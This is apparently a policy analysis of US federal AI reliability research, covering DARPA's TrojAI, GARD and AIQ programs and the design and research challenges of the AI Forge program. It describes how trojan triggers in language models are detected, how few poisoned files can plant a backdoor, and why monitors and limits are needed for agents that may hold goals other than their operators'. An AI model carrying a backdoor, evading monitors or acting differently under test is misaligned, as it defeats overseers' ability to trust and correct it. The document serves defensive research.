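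The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model, without running it. It is fast and worked best on small models, but in large ones a trojan's traces become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judged it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

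Trigger inversion is easier with images than with text. Software can adjust each pixel slightly and continue in whichever direction brings the model closer to misbehaving. Words have no in-between values, and, as with the saboteur's eight-letter string, there are too many possible phrases to try them all. Some methods narrow the search, but a trigger may not be a fixed phrase. It could be a topic, or a sign that the conversation is taking place after a certain date.

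TrojAI scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In an April 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0, but every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5. In an earlier round, on smaller models that answered questions about a text, a similar change typically lowered the detectors' scores by less than 0.05.

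An attacker might accept an unreliable trigger, because one that works a third of the time still does a lot of damage if thousands of people use the model.

The evaluators also tested an interpretability method called a linear probe. They recorded a model's internal activity on inputs with and without a trigger, averaged each group, and used the difference between the averages to classify new inputs. Across trojans in 40 language models, the probes had a median score of 0.993. They did worse, averaging 0.865, when the evaluators had trained the model to misbehave at a random point after the trigger instead of immediately.

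Building such a probe requires examples of the trigger, however. The method therefore shows that a trojan leaves a recognizable trace inside the model, but it doesn't offer a way to find an unknown trojan. The evaluators also found that sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's activity into separate meaningful features, had difficulty isolating a trojan without labeled examples.

Removing a trojan remains harder than finding one. The program's repair methods made triggers less effective, but defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean." Some clean models also had "natural trojans," weaknesses learned from accidental patterns in their training data. These caused false alarms, but a buyer might still want to know about them because an attacker could exploit them in the same way.

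The perfect scores show that trigger inversion and related methods can work on a language model with a simple trojan. Reese and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they call language models a "security crisis" and say that they make traditional detection methods obsolete. But TrojAI largely left out models with more than seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The largest version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion. The program also didn't cover advanced reasoning models or AI agents, which were among the systems the armed forces most wanted by 2026.

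GARD's work also carried over unevenly to language models. Its toolbox sorts attacks into four kinds, all of which apply to them: misleading a model in use, corrupting its training, copying it, and extracting information about its training data. But defenses that assume an attacker makes only small, invisible changes to an image are much less useful when the attacker can type anything.

### Guarantees

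Because testing can't rule out rare failures, DARPA also paid for research on mathematical guarantees. Its Assured Autonomy program received $15.7 million in fiscal 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, and the agency requested $25.6 million for 2020. Researchers were to prove safety properties of machine-learning systems and build monitors that detect when conditions no longer resemble the training data. Such a monitor could signal that a targeting aid trained on images of deserts is now receiving images of snow.

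In one test problem from Boeing, a neural network used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft had drifted from the centerline of a taxiway. Researchers added monitors that could slow or stop the plane if the estimate looked unreliable. This is a sensible way to use a component that nobody fully understands, and it doesn't require explaining how the network works.

The approach requires an exact definition of safe behavior. "Stay within a few meters of the centerline" is easy to express mathematically, but "don't mislead the analyst" is not. Proofs about neural networks also require much more computation as the networks grow. An outside monitor can still be used with language models, but the guarantees mostly can't be extended to them yet.

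DARPA's AI Quantified (AIQ) program aimed to develop mathematical guarantees for generative AI. Its solicitation, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), stated that methods for guaranteeing what an AI system can and cannot do "do not currently exist." DARPA wanted mathematicians to derive results about how models generalize, and separate teams to check those results on real models, including Llama.

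The work has three levels. Researchers first predict a model's performance on specific problems, then on classes of problems, and finally work out which kind of model would suit a given class, for example whether Llama or Microsoft's Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning. First-level predictions should fall within 5% of the measured value.

This research is closer to the plan's goal than anything in XAI, because DARPA scores it on prediction. But the 5% target is for overall performance, so a method could predict a model's average score almost perfectly and still miss the rare failures that matter most to a commander.

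AIQ has two phases of 18 months each, and DARPA told applicants to budget for a start on January 15, 2025. On that schedule, the teams were six months into the first phase when the plan appeared in July 2025, and would finish in January 2028. DARPA had committed to the work by then, but the teams had had little time to produce results.

DARPA had smaller programs in the same area. For ANSR, it solicited proposals for systems that combine machine learning with explicit logical rules, which are easier to check. For ASIMOV, it wanted benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military task is and whether an autonomous system is ready for it.

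### The National Science Foundation

NSF paid for work with fewer ties to the military. In 2023 it launched the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two longtime philanthropic funders of AI safety research. The partners planned to spend about $20 million, and NSF announced the first $10.9 million in awards that autumn. Applicants had to back their safety claims with mathematical or empirical evidence.

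Private donors backed this research before the White House took it up. Because philanthropists paid for part of the NSF program, its total funding may overstate the government's own commitment. Even that total was less than DARPA's request for XAI in 2020 alone.

In 2024, NSF awarded $9 million to a team led by Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which may matter more for interpretability. Few university laboratories can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and companies that sell access to their models usually return only the output, which is of little use for studying a model's internal activity. The Fabric runs large models on shared computers. Researchers send it short programs that read or change a model's internal activity partway through a calculation, and they get the results back.

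This removes an obstacle that XAI's researchers had avoided by working with small models. The Fabric can host only models whose developers have released the weights, so it doesn't give academics access to the strongest models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Did the plan relabel existing work?

There is a good case that the plan gave existing research a new name. Its justification resembles the one DARPA gave for XAI, and its entry mentions none of the earlier programs. DARPA had also regrouped its AI research under a new name before. In 2018 it announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion that DARPA describes as a portfolio of "some 50 new and existing programs." Its aims included robustness and explainability. DefenseScoop reports that the Biden administration requested a further $310 million in fiscal 2025 for AI Forward, a later initiative on trustworthy AI.

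The plan's proposed partnership between DARPA and CAISI had a partial precedent in TrojAI. IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, funded the research for that program, and NIST ran the tests.

The charge that the plan renamed existing work is strongest for robustness, because SABER was already under way, and weaker for interpretability. XAI had ended four years earlier, so DARPA had no large program on explanation left to rename. AIQ mainly aimed to predict and guarantee performance, and SABER mainly aimed to attack battlefield systems, rather than to trace why a language model gives a particular answer. Control was newer still, since none of these programs focused mainly on keeping a general-purpose AI agent within its user's intentions.

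By July 2025 the government had good test methods, several useful tools and some evidence that explanations help people in the right circumstances. It could not reliably find a subtle trojan in a large language model or be sure of removing one, and its researchers had done little work on agents. Academics could examine large open models but not the closed ones that the military was about to buy. CAISI already had agreements with the companies that made the closed models, so including it gave the new program a chance to examine them, which XAI and GARD could not do.

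## How does AI Forge choose and pay for research?

AI Forge pays US universities for research projects of up to a year, on problems that defense agencies, intelligence agencies and AI companies helped choose. DARPA calls these projects Project Ventures. A Governing Council selects the teams, and a nonprofit called Riverside Research handles their contracts. The first round of applications had closed by late August 2026, but no award appears to have been made public as of November 25.

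### How the program started

In January 2026, the organizers held a workshop for eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. DARPA wrote in its guide for researchers that the participants reached "consensus" on the research challenges, and that the organizers had talked to the people who wrote the AI Action Plan. The guide mentions no academics at the workshop, although academics would do the research.

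DARPA didn't name the eight companies. The workshop took place about a month before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, so Anthropic may have helped set the agenda before the program's parent department tried to exclude the company.

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge on June 1, ten months after the plan, and published a first list of 15 challenges. That day, before any call for proposals, DARPA also issued a request for information to find out what universities could do. The request, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), gave each university three weeks to send one response of up to eight pages, approved by its provost or a similar official.

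DARPA asked universities about their past research, computing facilities, links to defense companies and ability to handle classified work. It also asked them to rank interpretability, control and robustness by interest, though it doesn't appear to have published the rankings. Another question asked whether the university had ever signed a subcontract with federal terms within 30 days of selection and, if not, what usually caused the delay, such as disputes over intellectual property or limits on publication.

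Three weeks is a short time for a large university to prepare a joint response. At the University of Colorado Boulder, the research office gave faculty until June 16 to describe their relevant achievements in at most 250 words, according to CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026). The office then had six days to combine their entries into one response.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses by the June 22 deadline and took them as proof of an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program. That probably overstates what the responses show, since each was only eight pages and didn't commit the university to anything, and universities rarely ignore an agency that is about to award funding. The number does show that DARPA had plenty of potential applicants.

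The forum that runs the program had 129 participating institutions by August 26, according to *About AI Forge*, a page on the program's website, which the company GovSignals operates. That is so close to the number of responses that most members probably joined simply by responding. They include MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Harvard, and many smaller institutions, such as Central Connecticut State University. Northeastern, which leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, is also a member. Stanford and Princeton aren't on the list.

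GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* stated by August 27 that "Cycle 1 is closed." If the solicitation went out after the June 22 deadline, as seems likely, universities had at most about nine weeks to apply.

### One proposal's path

Suppose a professor at a state university wants to build a monitor that warns when an AI agent starts to stray from its instructions. Her university must first belong to the forum, because Riverside Research sends the solicitation only to members. Joining doesn't require an existing federal contract.

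She then needs her university's support, because each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, and it must come with a signed letter of endorsement. If a university submits two, the reviewers consider only the first one that meets the requirements. The university therefore makes the first selection, without any say from AI Forge, and a vice president for research may have to choose among a dozen laboratories.

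The limit keeps the number of abstracts manageable, since 129 members can send at most 129. It also applies equally to Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Georgia, so the second-best idea at a university with many AI researchers may never reach the reviewers. However, researchers can co-lead any number of other universities' abstracts, so a group whose own university doesn't choose its idea can look for a partner elsewhere to submit it.

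The professor's abstract can be up to five pages long and must address a single challenge. She emails the abstract to Riverside Research with a cost estimate, a declaration of any intellectual property the team already owns, forms for foreign participants and the CVs of key staff.

Riverside Research passes the submissions to the Governing Council, which decides who may present at an event called Pitch Day. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors of AI Forge, including DARPA, NSF, CAISI, IARPA, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command. But its page doesn't name the council's members, explain how they vote, or make clear whether AI companies have seats. It mentions a technical review of the abstracts but doesn't name the reviewers. The solicitation has a section on evaluation criteria, so the universities may know more than the public does about how submissions are selected.

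If the council picks the professor, she or one of her co-leaders presents the project, preferably in person. Her university generally pays for the trip. The council then chooses the winners and gives their names to Riverside Research, which notifies the teams and negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The work lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

DARPA held an earlier pitch day in December 2024 for projects combining AI and biotechnology. DARPA (2024) reported that 42 of the 77 presenters won awards, including 29 who were new to the agency. DARPA could sign those agreements on the day, but the professor would have to wait for her subcontract. Her chances would probably be much worse too. DARPA expected to make "several" Project Venture awards a year. If all 129 members submitted an abstract and the council funded six, fewer than one in 20 would succeed.

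The published process does not provide for a second year. DARPA wrote in its guide that it wants to make these problems less risky so that AI companies will invest in them, which suggests it expects industry to continue the successful work. Universities can revise a rejected abstract and resubmit it in a later cycle if the idea still fits one of that cycle's challenges.

### Riverside Research's role

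DARPA ordinarily signs agreements directly with research teams, but AI Forge uses a nonprofit, Riverside Research, as an intermediary. Riverside Research issues the solicitation, collects the abstracts, negotiates the terms and approves any outside partners, while the council makes the scientific choices. This could save time, because the nonprofit can prepare one standard subcontract and reuse it. It also makes the awards harder to trace, since a list of DARPA's contracts would show Riverside Research and not the universities.

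Riverside Research (2026) describes itself as a national security nonprofit, and it also does research for DARPA. In October 2026 it announced that it and Oklahoma State University had won DARPA funding to develop a radar sensor. That project creates no obvious conflict of interest, because Oklahoma State wasn't in the AI Forge forum in August. A conflict would be more likely if Riverside Research negotiated an AI Forge subcontract with a university that was also its partner or competitor on other defense work. The council's control over selection reduces that risk.

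### Who may take part

Each project has one principal investigator, who must spend at least 20% of their time on it for the whole year. Co-leaders have no minimum. Because so little of the leader's time is guaranteed, postdocs and graduate students would probably do most of the work.

The principal investigator and co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. In June, DARPA expected to apply this rule to all key research staff. By August the terms were looser, and a researcher on an H-1B work visa could be a project's technical lead, though not its official leader. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, still has to submit a written justification and two identity documents, and needs approval before taking part in the pitch phase.

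These rules prevent many people from leading projects. A large share of the doctoral students and young professors in American computer science were born abroad, and some professors spend years on a temporary visa before they get permanent residence. Such a professor could come up with the idea, write the abstract and direct the experiments, but would need a colleague to lead the project and spend a day a week on it.

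The security benefit of the citizenship rule is hard to see, because the projects are fundamental research, meaning unclassified work that scientists normally publish. AI Forge also expects teams to release their results under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone, including a foreign military, use, change and sell the software. The rule can't keep these results secret, but it may serve other purposes, such as controlling who meets defense officials and hears about the weaknesses that worry them, and who sees a dangerous finding before the team decides whether to publish it.

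The lead applicant must be a US university or a military academy. A university may bring in a company if Riverside Research approves, but national laboratories can't take part even as partners. This excludes Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has some of the world's fastest computers and decades of experience in judging whether nuclear weapons will work without exploding them. The rules also exclude the research centers that the government sponsors at universities and nonprofits to work on defense problems. This is odd because DARPA's June request had asked universities to describe their agreements with one group of these, the university-affiliated research centers.

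Excluding the laboratories is defensible because the government already funds them and can give them AI work directly, and they might win much of the money if they could compete. But letting them join as junior partners would have avoided that problem while giving the universities access to their expertise.

The rules also prevent independent AI safety nonprofits from leading a project. This matters most for the field of AI control, where one such nonprofit, Redwood Research, did much of the early work.

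### Money, computing and models

In June, DARPA advertised projects of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher," but the cap in the first cycle was $1.5 million. Neither DARPA nor GovSignals explains the difference.

The $1.5 million has to cover salaries, tuition, travel, partners and the university's overhead, such as buildings and administration. If overhead adds 50% to the direct costs, the team has $1 million left for the research itself. At $100,000 per person for salary and benefits, that would pay for ten researchers for a year. By comparison, Charles River Analytics' four-year contract for explainable AI came to about $2 million a year. A Project Venture can spend nearly as much per year, but it lasts only one year.

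AI Forge pays for computing separately, so teams leave it out of their main budget and estimate how much cloud computing and how many model credits they need. The estimate has no fixed limit, but they have to justify it. DARPA didn't specify whether its June range included computing, so the real reduction may be smaller than it looks. For a team that runs thousands of long tests on a frontier model, free computing could be worth more than another $500,000 in salaries.

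Access to models is the program's main attraction for academics. In the June announcement, Marge, DARPA's program manager for AI Forge, said some research needs "both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work," which companies and universities find difficult to do separately. A professor with an ordinary grant can buy access to a commercial model but may run out of money before completing enough trials to measure a rare failure.

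It is less clear what the teams can do with the models. Credits normally buy only a model's outputs. Researchers can use these to study how an agent behaves, build a monitor around it or try to attack it, but not to trace a decision inside the model. DARPA promised "access to frontier-scale compute and models" in its guide, and the first cycle provided it through the cloud. Neither the guide nor GovSignals' answers to applicants promise access to the internals of a closed model.

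Without access to companies' closed models, interpretability teams would be limited to the open models they can already study through the National Deep Inference Fabric, and AI Forge would mainly give them more computing power. A company could let university researchers run supervised experiments on its own systems. If AI Forge arranges even one or two such agreements, it will give academics access that earlier federal programs couldn't.

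### What the companies do

Besides helping to set the agenda, companies are supposed to join the forum alongside universities and the government. DARPA announced in June that the forum would "fund, guide, and manage" the projects, which could mean that companies contribute money, advice or only access to their models. DARPA also told universities that it might show their responses to company representatives who later joined the forum.

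DARPA tells companies on its program page that taking part can "expand national security credibility" and let them "leverage the brainpower" of leading academics. It also offers them a chance to help shape how the next generation of AI systems will be verified. A company that joins would get free research on the reliability of its products, a better chance of defense sales and a say in how the government checks the AI it buys.

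That voice is the main reason to worry about the companies' influence. Reliability research can lead to tests that a product fails or purchasing rules that are expensive to meet, so a company might prefer that the government study something else. Because the workshop sought consensus, it may have been easy for one participant to block a topic.

The June challenges show little sign of this. One is to find ways to trace a system's failures without access to its internals, which would let a customer investigate a product without the developer's help. Another is to develop robustness tests credible enough for deciding whether a system may be used. Both could cost companies sales. But the published list doesn't show what the participants left out, and DARPA hasn't said which proposals they rejected. DARPA could settle much of the question by publishing the companies' names and the topics they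 discussed.

Companies could also influence the program through hiring. DARPA wants a "robust exchange of talent" between universities, companies and government. The universities' responses name their key AI researchers and describe their expertise, so recruiters could use the responses to find candidates. Companies can pay far more than universities, so most of the movement may be from universities to companies.

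As of August 26, GovSignals' list of participants included government sponsors and universities but no companies, though some companies may have joined without publicity. Until DARPA names them, outsiders can't tell which models the teams can study, or whether the eight companies that helped choose the problems are also helping solve them.

### Has anyone won?

On August 26, GovSignals showed no active projects or published results, which was unsurprising because the first cycle had just closed.

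Three months later, as of November 25, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* named no winning teams and gave no date for the first Pitch Day. Neither DARPA, NSF nor any university seems to have announced a first-cycle award. Universities usually publicize a grant of this size quickly, so their silence is some evidence that Riverside Research hadn't signed many subcontracts by then. But a sponsor can ask winners to wait for a joint announcement.

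The second cycle is partly under way. The agencies had promised to update the challenges every six months and roughly kept to that timetable, publishing a new set of nine by November 25. The new set adds AI assurance as a fourth field. But the website still had a notice that the next application schedule "will be published on October 23rd," a month after that date had passed.

The cycle may be late, or nobody may have updated the page. On October 24, DARPA's program page still described the forum as something it "will establish," two months after the forum had closed its first round of applications. Approved universities can see opportunities on the website that the public can't, so they may already have the schedule.

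The delay matters more for AI Forge than for most programs. A 12-month project that started in December 2026 would end with its final demonstration in December 2027, almost two and a half years after the plan called for the research.

### Is it better than an ordinary grant?

A typical DARPA program lasts three to five years under a single program manager, while NSF usually has expert panels review proposals, according to Granted (2026), a commercial blog about research funding. AI Forge's projects are shorter, and a council chooses them.

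AI Forge's application deadlines aren't unusually short. For comparison, the DARPA office that runs it posted another AI solicitation, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), on June 10, 2026, with abstracts due on June 30. Any speed advantage would have to come after selection, which is why DARPA asked universities whether they could sign a subcontract in 30 days.

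SABER, the program on attacking battlefield AI, made its one listed award almost nine months after responses were due. AI Forge would match that pace if it made its first award in late May 2027, so it could still turn out to be fast even though it had no public winners by late November.

The council should be good at choosing relevant projects if its members come from the sponsoring agencies. Cyber Command knows which failures would hurt its operations, and a professor on an NSF panel probably doesn't. But the professor is more likely to notice that a proposed method has already failed elsewhere. AI Forge hasn't disclosed whether its technical review includes independent academics, who could provide that expertise.

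The one-year limit is the hardest part of the design to defend. A new team might spend the first three months hiring, so the limit favors laboratories that already have the right people. A doctorate usually takes five years or more, so a student who joins a project will need another source of money long before graduating. Good results can also take time. In an earlier program, Charles River's team didn't show that its explanations helped people until its final study, so one year of funding might have produced only the early failure.

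DARPA says AI changes too quickly for long projects. In slides for an August 2026 talk, Marge (2026) listed seven notable AI releases between January 2025 and February 2026, three of them in the final month. The explainable AI program also supports this point, since it ended a year before ChatGPT appeared.

But faster releases mainly make results about particular models go out of date sooner. A year is enough to build a benchmark, test a known method on a new kind of agent or find out why a monitor fails. It is probably too short for what DARPA calls "foundational" research, such as developing a general account of which mechanisms inside a model cause its behavior. A team working on that would need several years of support and could test its ideas on each new generation of models in that time. AI Forge could keep its short projects and still offer this by letting the council extend the ones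 that do well at their demonstrations.

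## Which problems did AI Forge set for researchers?

In its June 2026 guide, DARPA posed 15 research challenges, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. It calls these areas "thrusts." Each challenge has a "driving question," background and a goal.

Suppose an army uses an AI agent to plan supply convoys, and the agent sends one down a mined road. Interpretability research would help officers find out why it chose that road. Control research would make the agent more likely to follow the commander's intent, and easier to stop when it didn't. Robustness research would deal with the possibility that the enemy had fed the agent false road reports. The officers may not know which kind of problem they have until they trace the cause.

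Each project addresses only one challenge, and DARPA expected to make several awards a year. If six teams won in the first year, at least nine of the 15 challenges would have no project.

### Interpretability

DARPA wants "operational interpretability," meaning explanations that particular people can use in their jobs. An officer about to send out a convoy needs to know within minutes whether to trust the route, while an accident investigator can spend a week on the AI agent's records.

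The most basic challenge is to establish which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions. DARPA objects that many current methods show only that some feature of the input "mattered," and it wants operators to be able to predict how a model will behave under stress. Another challenge is to explain failures without seeing inside the model. Further challenges are to automate explanations for different users and kinds of data while checking that the explanations are true, and to trace how an agent forms goals, makes plans, and uses its tools and memory.

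The fifth challenge, how to judge scientific work done by AI systems that may know more than human experts, doesn't fit well under interpretability or robustness. A chemist can confirm that a new compound works by making and testing it, without knowing how the AI arrived at it.

The challenge on explaining failures from the outside is especially relevant to the military because it usually can't examine the internals of the models it buys. Suppose the supply agent takes 3,000 steps over a week and on Friday orders 400 filters that don't fit the army's trucks. The mistake could have come from an outdated manual it read on Monday, a note it saved on Wednesday or the wording of Friday's request. DARPA asks for tools that can identify the root cause and provide evidence that others can test. The tools should also monitor agents continuously and keep verifiable records, so that officials can assign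 responsibility.

Investigators could restart the agent from a saved point and count how often it repeats the mistake. If it orders the wrong filters in 2 of 50 runs from Monday morning but in 45 of 50 from Wednesday morning, the cause probably lies in between. They could halve the interval repeatedly, narrowing 3,000 steps to a single step in about 12 rounds, or 600 runs. They could then replace the outdated manual with the current one and see whether the mistake disappears.

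This works best when a single step caused most of the damage. If two manuals contained the same error, correcting only one would change nothing, and the investigators might wrongly rule out both. They would also need a copy of everything the agent had dealt with that week, including web pages and colleagues' replies.

To test such a tool, a team could plant errors at known steps in several hundred runs and count how often the tool finds them. A high score would be encouraging but not conclusive, because natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. The team could also correct the causes the tool identifies and check whether new runs fail less often.

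### Control

DARPA's control thrust covers ways to specify goals, prevent unintended behavior, correct systems quickly and keep human oversight workable as AI becomes more capable. In its June announcement, DARPA said it sought evidence that today's models behave reliably and within limits, and groundwork for human control of more capable future systems.

The five challenges cover a system's development and use. DARPA wants models that recognize their own uncertainty and ask for help. It wants records of where each component came from, including any code that other AI agents wrote. It also wants enforceable limits on what agents may do and see, and ways to correct them while they work. The remaining challenge is to predict how well an agent will perform before anyone relies on it.

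DARPA uses "control" in two ways. Its general definition is about an agent doing what people want, but for the challenge on limits, DARPA tells researchers to assume that the agent "may not be inherently trustworthy," since it may have learned goals that differ from its operator's. This second use is close to the narrower meaning common among AI safety researchers. Some of these researchers welcomed the program. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the program's work a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military applications.

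The definition is also unclear about whose intent counts. If the supply agent's user asked for a route that the commander had forbidden, an agent that reliably carried out the user's intent would be out of the commander's control.

The challenge on predicting performance addresses a common problem with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. An agent may do well on them but badly in the field, where conditions change. DARPA wants evaluators to disturb the agent's surroundings and watch how it responds. For the supply agent, they might cut off its weather data or close a bridge halfway through a delivery.

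A solution would give officials a forecast of how the agent will perform in a particular use. They could combine this forecast with evidence from monitoring and interpretability in an "assurance case," a structured argument that a system is fit for its purpose.

Success is easier to judge here than in most of the other challenges, because evaluators can compare forecasts with results. Before a field exercise, they might predict that the agent will complete 90% of deliveries in normal conditions and 70% with the bridge closed. If it completes 88% and 40%, the method predicts performance well in routine conditions but not during disruption.

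DARPA also wants evaluators to estimate the risk of rare disasters, and those estimates are much harder to check. By the rule of three, an exercise with 100 deliveries and no disasters shows only that the disaster rate is probably below 3%. An evaluator who predicted one disaster in 10,000 deliveries could be badly wrong without the exercise revealing it.

### Adversarial robustness

For the robustness thrust, DARPA assumes a "thinking adversary" who observes a defense and adapts to it. The attacker may corrupt the data used to train a model, or probe a finished system repeatedly, perhaps with another AI that can try thousands of attacks a second. Other challenges concern groups of agents in which an attacker has taken over some members, and systems that keep learning while in use. DARPA also wants robustness benchmarks credible enough to support decisions about whether a system may be used.

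The challenge on training data concerns the enormous collections of internet text that developers use to train large language models. DARPA thinks that guaranteeing the integrity of all this text is "likely intractable." It also warns that a small, constant number of malicious files can create a backdoor, so a larger dataset doesn't dilute the attack.

If 200 files are enough, they make up one in 5 million of a dataset with a billion files. Auditors who read a random 1% of it would read 10 million files and come across about two of the 200, which might look ordinary.

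DARPA therefore asks for ways to limit the damage without finding the bad files. It suggests training methods that resist poisoning, tests sensitive enough to detect a backdoor's effects, and methods that provably limit how much suspect data can influence a model.

Voting is one way to get such a bound. Suppose researchers split a dataset into 101 parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote on every answer. Ten poisoned files can be in at most ten parts, so they can corrupt at most ten votes. If the models choose an answer by 70 votes to 31, the poisoned files can't have changed the result, because without them the vote would still have been at least 60 to 41.

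The guarantee is exact, but each model learns from only about 1% of the data. That might be enough for classifying images, but it would make a poor general-purpose language model. A useful solution would have to give some of the same protection with much less loss of ability.

A fair test would use two groups. The attackers would poison the data to plant a backdoor, changing no more than an agreed number of files, and the defenders would train the model without knowing what had changed. The defenders would succeed if the backdoor rarely worked and the model still did its normal job well. The attackers should get another attempt after studying the defense, since a real enemy would.

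### The second cycle

The second cycle added a thrust, AI assurance, which concerns evidence that justifies trusting a system for a particular use. The thrust's guiding question also covers whether people can verify difficult results that AI produces.

GovSignals lists a title for each of the nine new challenges and a guiding question for each of the four thrusts. The matches with the June challenges in this table are inferences from those titles and questions.

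| Second-cycle challenge | Closest June challenges | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| Predict Emerging Failure | Causes inside models; tracing agents | Early warning becomes a separate goal |
| Establish Causal Accountability | Causes inside models; failures seen from outside | Merged |
| Enforce Authorized Bounds | Limits on agents; correction during use | Merged |
| Verify Steerability as Objectives and Conditions Change | Models that recognize uncertainty and follow intent | Kept, with more stress on change |
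| Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation | Limits on agents, in part | Mostly new |
| Preserve Mission Integrity Against Adaptive Adversaries | Adaptive attackers; groups of agents | Merged |
| Sustain Secure and Available AI Through Compromise and Disruption | Groups of agents; poisoned data, in part | More emphasis on recovery |
| Verify Scientific Outputs of AI Systems that Exceed Human Expertise | Judging AI's scientific work | Moved from interpretability to assurance |
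| Maintain Defensible Mission Assurance Over Time | Predicting performance; robustness benchmarks; origin of components | Merged and moved to assurance |

Two of the June challenges, automated explanations for different users and the security of systems that keep learning, have no obvious successor, though they may survive within broader challenges. The interpretability thrust now focuses on whether people can detect failures early enough to act, establish what caused them and correct them. That puts less weight on explaining ordinary outputs to ordinary users, which may be sensible given the mixed results of the earlier user studies.

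Predicting failures was already an active research topic. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues study groups of AI agents in which one agent's mistake spreads because the others accept it. Earlier work mostly identified the responsible agent after the task had ended, whereas their auditor sees only the steps taken so far and must decide at each one whether to let the task continue.

False alarms are likely to be a serious problem. Suppose one task in 1,000 fails, and a monitor catches 90% of failures but also raises an alarm on 1% of the tasks that are going well. Out of 100,000 tasks, it would catch 90 failures and interrupt 999 tasks that were going well. Only about one alarm in 12 would be real, and busy operators might start to ignore the alarms. AI Forge would therefore have to judge a monitor by its false alarms as well as by the failures it catches.

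The challenge on autonomous research and development grew from a brief passage in the June guide, where DARPA wrote that an AI scientist that went "rogue" could do physical or digital harm and that strict limits should contain it. According to GovSignals, the control thrust concerns whether people can keep "effective authority" as "automated AI capabilities grow," so the new version may also cover AI systems that help build other AI systems.

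The greater emphasis on recovery brings AI Forge closer to ordinary cybersecurity, where defenders assume that some attacks will succeed. DARPA had already asked in June for groups of agents that keep working after losing some members to an enemy. The new robustness question adds the task of restoring secure operations afterwards. The word "Available" in the challenge's title suggests that it also covers simpler attacks, since an enemy who can't fool the supply agent could still cut its connection.

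The challenge on maintaining assurance over time is the most relevant to Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new models, because a method for deciding which old test results still hold would save a lot of retesting.

### What could a team finish in a year?

None of the 15 June challenges has a numerical target. By contrast, DARPA's AI Quantified program required some predictions to fall within 5% of the measured value. AI Forge's council could still agree on a numerical target with each winning team.

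Some challenges would be easy to turn into numerical targets. A team could promise to find the planted cause of a failure in 80% of runs, or to reduce a backdoor's success rate from 95% to 5% without making the model noticeably worse. The second target would be a fair test only if the attackers could respond to the defense.

Other challenges are closer to aspirations. DARPA wants groups of agents that are "architecturally incapable" of being manipulated into catastrophic failure. No finite number of tests could establish that, and a proof would need an exact definition of catastrophe. DARPA also wants operators to "fully trace, audit, and understand" an agent's decisions, but it doesn't specify how anyone would recognize full understanding.

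A team could probably build a tool for tracing failures from the outside in a 12-month project, at least for planted errors. It could probably also develop a method for listing how two versions of a model differ in behavior, which DARPA suggests under the challenge on the origin of components. Neither requires access to a model's internals, so the team could use commercial models through the cloud.

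Judging AI's scientific work may take more than a year, because experiments to check its predictions in biology or materials science can outlast the project. Slow poisoning of a system that keeps learning is also hard to study in the time available. Researchers can speed up the attack in a simulation, but they have to show that a slower attack would behave the same way.

The work on training data is hard to do at full scale. Even with computing paid for separately, a university team could hardly train a frontier model from scratch dozens of times to compare defenses. The team could instead poison the smaller dataset used to adapt an existing open model, but that would answer only part of DARPA's question.

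Other funders allow more time for similar work. Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years, according to *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*. AI Forge's first-cycle cap was higher, at $1.5 million, but a multi-year Schmidt Sciences project would give a team time to investigate why a method failed in the first year.

Revising the challenges every six months helps AI Forge keep up with the technology but makes it harder for researchers to plan. A group whose proposal on continual learning lost in the first cycle may find that no challenge in the second cycle fits it.

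### Overlap with companies

Companies already have commercial reasons to work on many of the challenges. A bank, for example, wants an agent that stays within its permissions, asks when it is unsure and doesn't obey instructions hidden in a customer's email. Developers can also change their own models, which most university teams can't do. Hospitals and law firms face a milder version of leaks between classification levels. But few businesses need a group of agents that can keep working after a hostile army captures some of them.

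Officials have not been entirely consistent about who should do the robustness work. DARPA launched AI Forge on June 1 on the premise that companies weren't concentrating on these problems. Four days later, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, put the responsibility for safeguarding models on the companies, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). The two positions are compatible, but a company might reasonably ask why it should pay for research that the government is funding at universities.

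Customers need some research that suppliers can't credibly do for them. A developer has a stake in the outcome of any investigation of its own product, so outside tools for tracing failures would be valuable even if the developer had better ones.

The evaluation challenges also overlap with work elsewhere in government. In July 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST would grade models in selected areas with exclusive test data. Secret questions address one of DARPA's complaints about benchmarks by making it harder for developers to train on the answers, but they don't address another, that models can recognize when they are being tested.

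### Disputable judgments

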